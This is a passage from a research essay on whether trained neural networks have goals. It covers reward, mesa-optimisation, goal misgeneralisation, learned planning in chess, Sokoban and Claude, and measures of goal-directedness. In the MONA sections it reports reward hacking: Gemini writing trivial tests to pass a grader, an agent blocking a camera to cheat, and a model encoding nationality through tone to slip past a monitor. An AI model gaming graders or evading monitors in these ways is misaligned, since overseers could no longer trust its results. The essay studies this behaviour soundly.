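The true value is about 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 1.7 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.397, and later steps return it to 1.414. The essay's claim that the program recovers from any value isn't quite right. From −1 it goes to −1.414, whose square is also 2. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops, although the loss there is higher than at any point nearby.

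Nothing in the program represents the minimum. The program stores its current estimate and a formula for the slope there. It also calculates the loss on each pass but never uses the result. It is goal-achieving in McFarland's sense because it stops when the slope is almost zero, but it would stop just as readily at a maximum.

The program does contain the number 2, which works like the setting on a thermostat. If we change it to 3, the program's estimate approaches 1.732, the square root of 3. The 2 arguably represents a goal for the square of the estimate, but the program has no record of which estimate will meet it. Similarly, when engineers train a network on examples with correct answers, the examples specify the answers, but nothing specifies the parameters that will produce them.

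### Training by reward

When there are no correct answers to copy, engineers can train a network by reward. A common method is the policy gradient. The network gives each available action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. It picks an action, receives a reward R, and the computer makes this update:

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a|s)

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s. The update multiplies this term by the reward, so the reward determines how strongly the update reinforces that action.

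Suppose a network with one parameter, θ, faces the fork from the earlier example, with seeds worth 2 on the left and fruit worth 10 on the right, ignoring discounting. It goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. The gradient term is 1 − p after going right and −p after going left. With a step size of 0.1, going right from θ = 0 raises θ by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the probability of going right to 62%. Going left lowers θ by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which lowers that probability to 47.5%.

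The seeds therefore also reinforce the choice that led to them, only more weakly. On average, θ changes by this amount per trip:

ηp(1 − p)(R_right − R_left)

At the start this is 0.1 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.2, so over many trips the network tends to go right more often.

The reward goes to the update rule, and the network receives only the situation at the fork. Suppose θ has reached 3, so the network goes right 95% of the time, and then the fruit spoils. A reward of 0 makes the update zero, so the network keeps going right until its occasional trips to the left bring θ down. In practice, engineers usually subtract an average reward from R, so that a below-average reward makes an action less likely. This correction also stops when training ends. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off chooses actions but no longer learns, whereas people go on learning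 while they act.

### Designer, update rule and network

The designer of the network at the fork has a goal, because she wants the network to collect fruit. The update rule is goal-seeking in McFarland's terms, because she chose it for its tendency to raise the reward and nothing in it represents the best parameters. It is harder to say whether the network has a goal.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the picture is blue enough. An observer would say it is trying to rid the world of blue things. But if somebody projects a blue hologram in front of it, it fires at the hologram every time it passes and ignores the projector. If it is fitted with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots those instead. The essay concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer",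 and that the goal belonged to its designers.

A comment beneath the essay describes a hypothetical second robot that behaves the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells and fires because it predicts that firing will leave fewer blue cells. Only the second robot has a goal in McFarland's sense. If both robots earned the same reward in training, the update rule could have produced either.

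So it may be true that "the system minimises loss", but this does not show whether the trained network pursues a goal. The square-root program minimises its loss, but its output is the number 1.414, which does not minimise anything. Likewise, a network trained to double numbers may simply multiply them by 2. If the correct answer became three times the number, the network would go on doubling until somebody retrained it. Training on chess might instead produce a network that compares moves by their likely consequences, although the training process would have minimised a loss in both cases.

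### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods. His test for a reward optimiser was whether it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The parts of its network that recognise rubbish and control its gripper are active at those moments, so the training updates strengthen them. The robot may later learn what the button does. But if no part of the network that aims at pressing the button was active when a reward came, no update has strengthened such a part, and the robot has no particular reason to press the button. If it has come to care about clean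 floors, it may even have a reason not to, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing over cleaning.

One reply is that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, so it should produce networks whose goal is reward. Turner answered that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If reaching the exit of a training maze earns the reward, and the exit is the only red object there, training favours a network that seeks red things as much as one that seeks reward. The formula for the average change gives the same result, since the change is zero when two ways of acting earn the same reward.

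Another reply is that certain learning methods provably find the policy with the most reward eventually. Turner pointed out that these proofs assume conditions that real agents do not meet. An agent that has to try every action might kill itself, and someone who never tries cocaine won't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

### Organisms as executors of adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists had already made a similar point about natural selection. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* opens with a line from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." In the essay's example, sugar and fat were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and a liking for them led people to the calories they needed. Many people now have more calories than is good for them, but they still like ice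 cream.

LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Taste buds don't work this way, because selection can only favour the genes of people whose tastes helped them survive and reproduce, and can't respond to one person's diet.

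McFarland could accept all of this, but it leaves open whether an animal represents a goal, as the case of Wright's plankton does. A person may represent one, for example when she drives across town for ice cream with a clear idea of the shop she is going to.

Turner used evolution as a counterexample to the claim that selection for something always produces agents that pursue it, since selection for fitness did not produce animals that pursue fitness. But selection might produce such agents in some cases. For most of history nobody had any idea of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for it that selection could strengthen. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward before anyone starts to train it by reward, so that later training might have a desire for reward to strengthen.

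### When training could favour pursuing reward

Suppose a language model has two routines for programming tasks. One tries to solve the task, and the other tries to produce whatever the grader will accept. The model uses the second on a fraction q of its attempts. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, the second routine may receive a slightly higher average reward, say 1 compared with 0.95. The formula then becomes ηq(1 − q) × 0.05, which is positive, so on average training shifts the model towards the second routine.

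But the shift is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model uses the grader routine. When the model uses the routine half the time, q(1 − q) is 0.25. When it uses the routine once in a thousand attempts, q(1 − q) is about 0.001, so the shift is about 250 times smaller. If it never uses the routine, there is no shift.

In effect, Turner assumed in 2022 that q would be close to zero early in training. He has since dropped that assumption for language models, because they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce it.

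The argument also does not cover every kind of agent. A program that searches through possible plans and scores each one with the reward function does optimise reward, because the engineer built that function into the search.

Recent experiments show that trained networks exploit their graders. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the network often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the network to behave like a bad programmer so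 that training would have something to improve.

In another of their experiments, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating in 91.5% of cases. The network started with no information about rewards or graders, and its only input was the positions of things on the grid. The reinforcement of successful moves is enough to explain why it acted on the mechanism that determined its reward.

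Turner regards most reported "reward hacking" as an unintended solution rather than a pursuit of reward for its own sake. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they want a high reward, but he points out that this could be loose talk for doing well, or an imitation of what people have written about AI. His test of offering reward and task completion separately would be more informative because, like outcome devaluation, it separates two things that normally go together.

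### Optimisation as robust convergence

Other writers call a process an optimiser without asking what it represents. *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so after a disturbance. A computer running a square-root program qualifies. So does a team building a house from a blueprint, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A tree qualifies because it can grow a new trunk after being cut down, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak case.

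Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because if we move one of them, they come to rest somewhere else. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because if we push it out of its orbit, it stays in the new one.

By this definition, training a network is usually an optimising system. But the definition doesn't require the system to want or represent anything, and the essay deliberately sets aside whether optimisation requires intentions. It treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. It also gives a network that identifies faces as an example of an AI system that is not an optimising system. So training can be an optimising system even when the trained network is not.

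According to the essay, we also may not always be able to identify the part of a system that does the optimising. Asking which part of a tree does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In the case of a training process, though, we can still ask what the designer, the update rule and the network each do by themselves, because engineers can copy a trained network to another computer and leave the training program behind.

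The essay's idea of *retargetability* comes closest to McFarland's. If a robot is carrying a vase to a table, changing a few cells of its memory can make it carry the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A represented goal would explain why the robot is so easy to retarget. However, we can also retarget the square-root program by changing its 2 to a 3, although it stores neither square root. Being easy to retarget is therefore evidence of a represented goal, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

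### Training a network to be short-sighted

Engineers can change what a training process favours by changing how far ahead it looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come many steps later, so it can reinforce the early steps of a long plan that no person understands. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method to prevent this, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It gives each action credit only for:

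r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later.

Going right at the fork brings no immediate reward, but an overseer who knows about the fruit might add an approval of 9 for that choice, so the network would still learn to make it. If a third path led, after several steps, to a way of faking the fruit count, ordinary reinforcement learning could pass credit for the faked count back to the choice of that path at the fork. MONA would reinforce that choice only if the overseer approved of it, and an overseer who saw no use in the path would have no reason to approve.

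The researchers tested this with simulated loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

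The network trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, and the monitor hardly penalised it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When a Welsh woman's expenses almost equalled her income, its summary described her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary described her as having very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary network's score but barely changed the MONA network's. Both had received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed credit for the decision back to the summary.

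An accident in this experiment bears on Turner's argument. In one run the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded. The ordinary network still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. A network that was pursuing reward for its own sake, and had learned how to get it, should have mentioned nationality to get the extra reward. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it rarely did so and had little chance to learn that doing so was rewarded.

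A network trained with MONA won't learn a good plan that its overseer cannot recognise as good. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, since they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating. Lower measured reward does not always mean worse performance, though. In the programming experiment, the MONA network earned less measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests that it had not written.

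The method also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan experiment, the network again learned to convey nationality when the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with a learned one. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. That run had about 1,500 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, so short training may explain much of the gap.

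Even a perfectly short-sighted objective does not guarantee a short-sighted network. Language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time, yet they can produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may pursue a long-term plan because of a "character" it acquired in other training, even if MONA does nothing to encourage the plan. MONA can sometimes remove existing behaviour. In the camera game, the researchers started with a network that always cheated and used MONA to train it to push in one box as intended, but the approval in that game counted against the moves that cheating required. If a network had a long-term goal and still took the best-rewarded action at every step of training, the updates would not tend to remove that goal.

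## Whether trained networks have goals

A network can keep a long-term goal through training only if networks can have goals at all. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this question its present form by distinguishing systems that have been optimised from systems that themselves optimise. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a cap that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. Most networks that classify images have likewise been optimised but do not optimise anything themselves.

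Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent could produce a network that works like this, because searching may be a good way to do well in training. The training process and the network would then both be optimisers, and their objectives might differ. Programmers write the training objective but not the network's own, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *mesa-objective* (from the Greek for "below"). The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training.

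This definition resembles McFarland's, since both require something explicit inside the system, not just good results. But the two definitions classify some cases differently. A thermostat with a dial represents its goal but doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent searches for parameters with a low loss, so Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser, although nothing in it represents the parameters it will end up with. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

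### The agent that missed the coin

Hubinger and colleagues gave an example similar to the maze with the red exit. If every door in training is red, nobody can tell whether an agent seeks doors or red things until they test it in a maze with blue doors.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent tended to miss it and run to the end of the level.

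We could say that the agent had acquired the wrong goal, and that it wanted to reach the end of the level and still had the skill to get there. We could also say that it had no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping when something was in the way. The agent would then resemble the robot that follows a lamp, and it would reach the end of the level only because its habit took it there.

Both descriptions fit what the agent did. It might be possible to distinguish between them with a level where the agent has to run a long way left before it can reach the right-hand end. An agent that represented the end and could plan a route might set off to the left, while one with a habit of moving right would get stuck. However, an agent that got stuck might still have the goal but be bad at planning routes.

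More varied training can remove the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper by the AI researcher Rohin Shah and others, describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent could then handle coins placed anywhere in the level. This fits Turner's argument that training equally favours anything that always accompanies reward, because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level. But it doesn't show that the new agent represented the coin as a goal, since "move towards the coin when it is on the screen" would also be a habit.

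### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell whether it is one. Chess is a good place to start because people know what looking ahead in chess involves.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. It still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

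In one of their puzzles, white can win only by moving a knight to g6. A pawn has to take the knight, and white then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could find the knight move because sacrifices tend to work in positions like this one. Or it could represent the later rook move and choose the knight move because of it.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that affected the network's preferred move. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced its internal activity for one square, at one layer, with the activity from the altered position. This technique is called *activation patching*. If the network became much less likely to choose the right move, the original activity for that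 square must have contained information that it needed.

The square where the player's *next* piece would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding g6 and the square the researchers had altered, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

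They also found a component that often carries information from h4 back to g6. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of these weights to zero lowered the probability of the right move from, say, 50% to 18% or less.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity. The probe was 92% accurate at predicting where the player's next piece would land. A similar probe was 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random parameters.

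The probe alone would show only that the network contains a prediction of its own later move. The patching shows that this information also helps to determine the present move. In McFarland's terms, the activity on h4 looks like a token, and the component that carries it to g6 is part of its user. The activity stands for a rook arriving on h4, a state for the player to bring about, though only as a step towards winning. The experiments did not identify anything that represents winning itself.

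Jenner and colleagues also did not show that the network searches, since they examined only the best line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but its ability to look ahead varied greatly between positions.

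However, look-ahead may not decide the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead failed or worked normally but was overruled. The paper argues that learned priors (general leanings acquired in training) can override look-ahead. If so, the network would resemble the overtrained rats.

The puzzles were also unusually favourable to look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the square where the player had just moved, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Engineers had also trained this version of Leela to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version, so it was more likely than most networks to learn something similar.

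### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned to play from reward. The agent's designers gave it no model of the game, but it ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

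Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when they used the agent's internal activity than when they used the picture of the board alone. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form paths from boxes to targets.

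These paths developed as the agent computed. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and the agent sometimes dropped a direct but impossible route for a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' readings matched its later actions more closely. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker than the rest, because it consists mainly of examples that look like evaluation.

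The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe had associated with "never step here" to the agent's internal activity for the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for stepping in that direction. In other levels, they did the same with the route of a box. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the researchers added random patterns of similar strength instead.

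| Layer altered | Agent's route, learned pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, learned pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The learned patterns clearly did better than the random ones, though results varied widely among the random patterns. The intervention is much like overwriting the coordinates in the night watchman robot's memory. The researchers found a physically identifiable item, worked out what it stood for and changed it, and the agent went a different way. This is stronger evidence than the recordings from rats' place cells, because the researchers both read the plan and changed it.

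However, the researchers rewrote only the route. The agent still pushed every box onto a target, and it could see the targets on the board throughout. The paths that grow backwards from targets suggest that the agent's computation treats the targets as places to reach, so this agent comes closer than the chess network to being goal-directed in McFarland's sense. It also resembles Hubinger and colleagues' optimiser, except that nobody has found a separate objective inside it that it uses to score its plans.

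The agent acquired all this by hill-climbing. Many small updates, none of which involved a plan, produced a network that plans. Bush and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during its first 50 million steps of training, and found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once it represented its future moves well enough. They also found signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary agent could learn to plan in any kind of environment.

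### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time, so they might write a rhyming couplet without planning ahead, choosing a rhyming word only at the end of the second line.

Researchers who examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found that, when writing rhyming verse, it often represents possible rhyme words before it starts a line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and it also changed the words leading up to it.

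They then inserted the pattern for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually after words that led up to it sensibly. The same kind of change had an effect only when made at the line break, which suggests that the model chose its rhyme there.

The pattern stands for a word that the model has not yet written, and changing the pattern changes the words that come before it. The pattern is therefore more than a prediction of how the line will finish. If writing counts as action, the word is a represented end that guides action. It is a very modest end, since the model uses it for about eight words and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would pursue it in the next poem or give anything up to achieve it.

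The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may have improvised the others, or it may have planned them in ways the researchers could not detect, because their method captures only part of what happens in the network.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Researchers can't look inside every system in this much detail, and often have only its behaviour to go on. They can't tell whether a system has goals by checking that its behaviour maximises a utility function, i.e. a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, because, as Shah has pointed out, such a function always exists. If the lamp-following robot broke down and spun on the spot all night, it would perfectly maximise a utility function that gives one point for every turn and takes one away for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, which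 is ideal at behaving like a bottle cap.

We learn nothing about a network from the fact that its behaviour maximises some utility function. A useful measure of goal-directedness has to restrict which functions count. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed one, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation by measuring how much better we can predict a system if we assume it is pursuing a certain goal.

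Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and goes one way or the other. Suppose its utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that pursues this utility with some degree of reliability chooses each action *a* with probability:

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / [sum of e^(βU) over all the actions]

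Here β (beta) measures how reliable the mouse is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more often. This formula assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does, which is where the "maximum entropy" in the name comes from. To measure a real mouse, we find the β that predicts its behaviour best and calculate:

MEG = average of log P(action taken) − log(1/n)

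Here n is the number of available actions, so the second term is the score for guessing at random. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which makes P equal to 0.8 for the correct direction. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random scores log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible value here.

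A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict what it does, and its MEG for cheese is 0. But if we allowed a utility function that rewards turning left, the mouse would score 0.69, just as the broken robot would score perfectly for spinning. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the experimenter use utility functions that cover outcomes in the world but not the system's own actions.

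This works less well in such a small world. If the outcome is which end of the corridor the mouse reaches, going left is practically the same as ending up at the left, so the mouse scores 0.69 again. In a larger world, many different sequences of actions can lead to the same place, so reaching it reliably is better evidence of a goal. The score also falls when a goal is easy. When the researchers enlarged the goal area in a small grid, the MEG of the best possible agent for that goal went down, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

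The measure depends on which outcomes the experimenter thinks of. It would presumably give the original CoinRun agent a low score for reaching the coin and a high one for reaching the end of the level. But it could not distinguish a wrong goal from a habit, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and both would produce the same behaviour in those levels. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that looking inside a network might distinguish such cases better.

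They also say that applying MEG to a language model's text would not be very insightful. The text is the model's action, so a model that always gave the same answer to a prompt would get the highest possible score whatever it wrote.

### Whether language models do their best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by giving models a goal and measuring how fully they used their abilities to achieve it. They use "goal-directedness" for this readiness to use available abilities, which is different from McFarland's sense. Their measure is:

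GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average performance on a task, R₀ is the performance expected from acting at random, and R* is the performance expected if the model used its abilities fully. A score of 1 therefore means that the model used its abilities fully, even if it performed poorly.

In one task, a model was given a few simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were unreliable. A random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose the researchers calculate, from how accurately a model estimates the height of a single block, that its towers should average 17 centimetres. If they actually average 16.5, the model's score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

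Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, and all took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Newer models may do better. The researchers left out the reasoning models of the time because these often invented the results of their own actions.

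The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, and mostly similarly in a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that they are measuring a fairly stable property of each model.

A high score is not evidence of a represented goal. The lamp-following robot would score 1 for reaching the lamp, because it always does as well as its sensors and motors allow. A low score is equally hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and that people and animals also weigh the goal they are given against other things, such as saving energy. A model that stops measuring early could be failing to pursue its goal or making the sort of trade-off McFarland expected of any well-designed system.

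### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It did worse when grids were larger or had more walls, as one would expect of a system pursuing the goal with limited ability. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance.

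A probe could reconstruct the type of each square (wall, open, goal or the agent itself) with about 70% accuracy. It placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even in the largest grids. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the grid that the probe reconstructed. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. But mistakes that fit an inaccurate map don't show that the model lacks a goal, just as a walker who takes a wrong turn because of a bad map can still have a destination.

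Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. After reasoning, longer sequences and the map were both harder to decode than before. The model may start reasoning with a rough plan and finish with little more than the next move, though the information could also have moved somewhere the probes did not cover.

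The main weakness of these findings is that nobody has shown that the model uses the map to make its choices. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity recorded when it was given a grid with the goal or the agent in a different place. Doing this at a single layer, in the places where the probes had read the map, did not change what the model did. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity at every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing everything the model had computed from the grid is close to showing it another grid, so this result reveals little about which representation the model uses. There is better evidence that the Sokoban agent uses a plan, because researchers could rewrite its plan directly.

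### Devaluing an outcome for a network

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ascribed a motive to OpenAI's agents in a report on their behaviour. Dennett would accept that description as long as it kept predicting what the agents did. But if the motive is more than a useful summary and corresponds to an outcome the agents represent, their behaviour should depend on what that outcome is worth to them. We could test this by making the outcome worthless to them, without retraining them, and seeing whether they stop pursuing it at once.

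This is the counterpart of spoiling a rat's food, and it needs similar precautions. Suppose a language model plays a text game in which it can open a red chest or a blue one on each turn, and its task is to collect as much money as it can. It learns during the game that the red chest holds silver and the blue chest holds copper, which is less valuable. After opening the red chest many times, it gets a message that the bank no longer accepts silver. The model then keeps choosing, but the game no longer shows it what it has found.

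A model that links the red chest to silver, and silver to money, should switch to the blue chest immediately, while one that was repeating the pattern of its earlier choices should carry on with the red chest. The message must not mention the chests, or the model could switch by following an instruction. In other runs, the message should devalue copper or a metal that isn't in the game, to check that the model doesn't switch regardless of what is announced. If the model keeps opening the red chest after silver is devalued, the experimenter should ask it separately which metal it would rather have, in case it missed or disbelieved the news.

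Arghal and colleagues did something close to this. In some of their grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. In others, they left the key but removed the door. The model picked up the key in every run when it needed the key, but in only 17% of runs when the key was useless. So whether the model collected the key depended largely on whether there was a door to open, and this change in behaviour required no retraining.

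The model was still somewhat drawn to the useless key. Three quarters of its wrong moves in those grids were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this. That looks like a mixture of a goal and a habit, as in rats with a moderate amount of practice. However, the key was useless from the start of each run, so the model never had to stop doing something that had previously worked.

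Everitt and colleagues devalued a whole task by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter and asking why it should bother. The model then did worse at building towers, especially with five blocks. The change was immediate, but the prompt practically invited the model not to try, and the model may have been imitating a person who had been told the same thing. A general drop in effort, like sluggishness in a sick rat, doesn't show that the model was pursuing a particular outcome. The experiments with stipulated pain are a better test in one respect, because the researchers attached the pain to a particular option. But they named that option in the prompt, so the model did not have to work out which action led to the bad outcome.

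The test can't be applied in this form to the Sokoban agent or the CoinRun agent, because their input contains no information about what an outcome is worth. A rat can become full or ill, and a language model can read an announcement, but these agents see only the board or the screen. Researchers can change the route instead, as with the blocked passage to the fruit. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the Sokoban agent seems to keep planning when walls appear and disappear. To devalue an outcome, an engineer would have to train an agent with an extra input for the worth of, say, coins and gems, then set that input to a combination of values absent from training.

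Passing the test with the chests would show that a language model can use a represented outcome when somebody has told it what to collect, but not that training had given it any goal of its own. The instruction and the contents of the chests would be in the model's input, like the measurements on the drawing of the shed.

To test whether training has given a model a goal, an experimenter would have to devalue something that the model pursues without instructions. Suppose a model has learned in training to write code that passes a grader's tests without solving the problem. The experimenter could tell it that nobody will run the tests this time and that a programmer will read the code instead. If the model had been aiming at the grader's approval, it should stop writing such code at once. If it understood and believed this but carried on, it would more probably have a habit that the grader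 had reinforced. But a model that stopped might have been trying to please whoever judges its work, with the grader's approval only a means to that.
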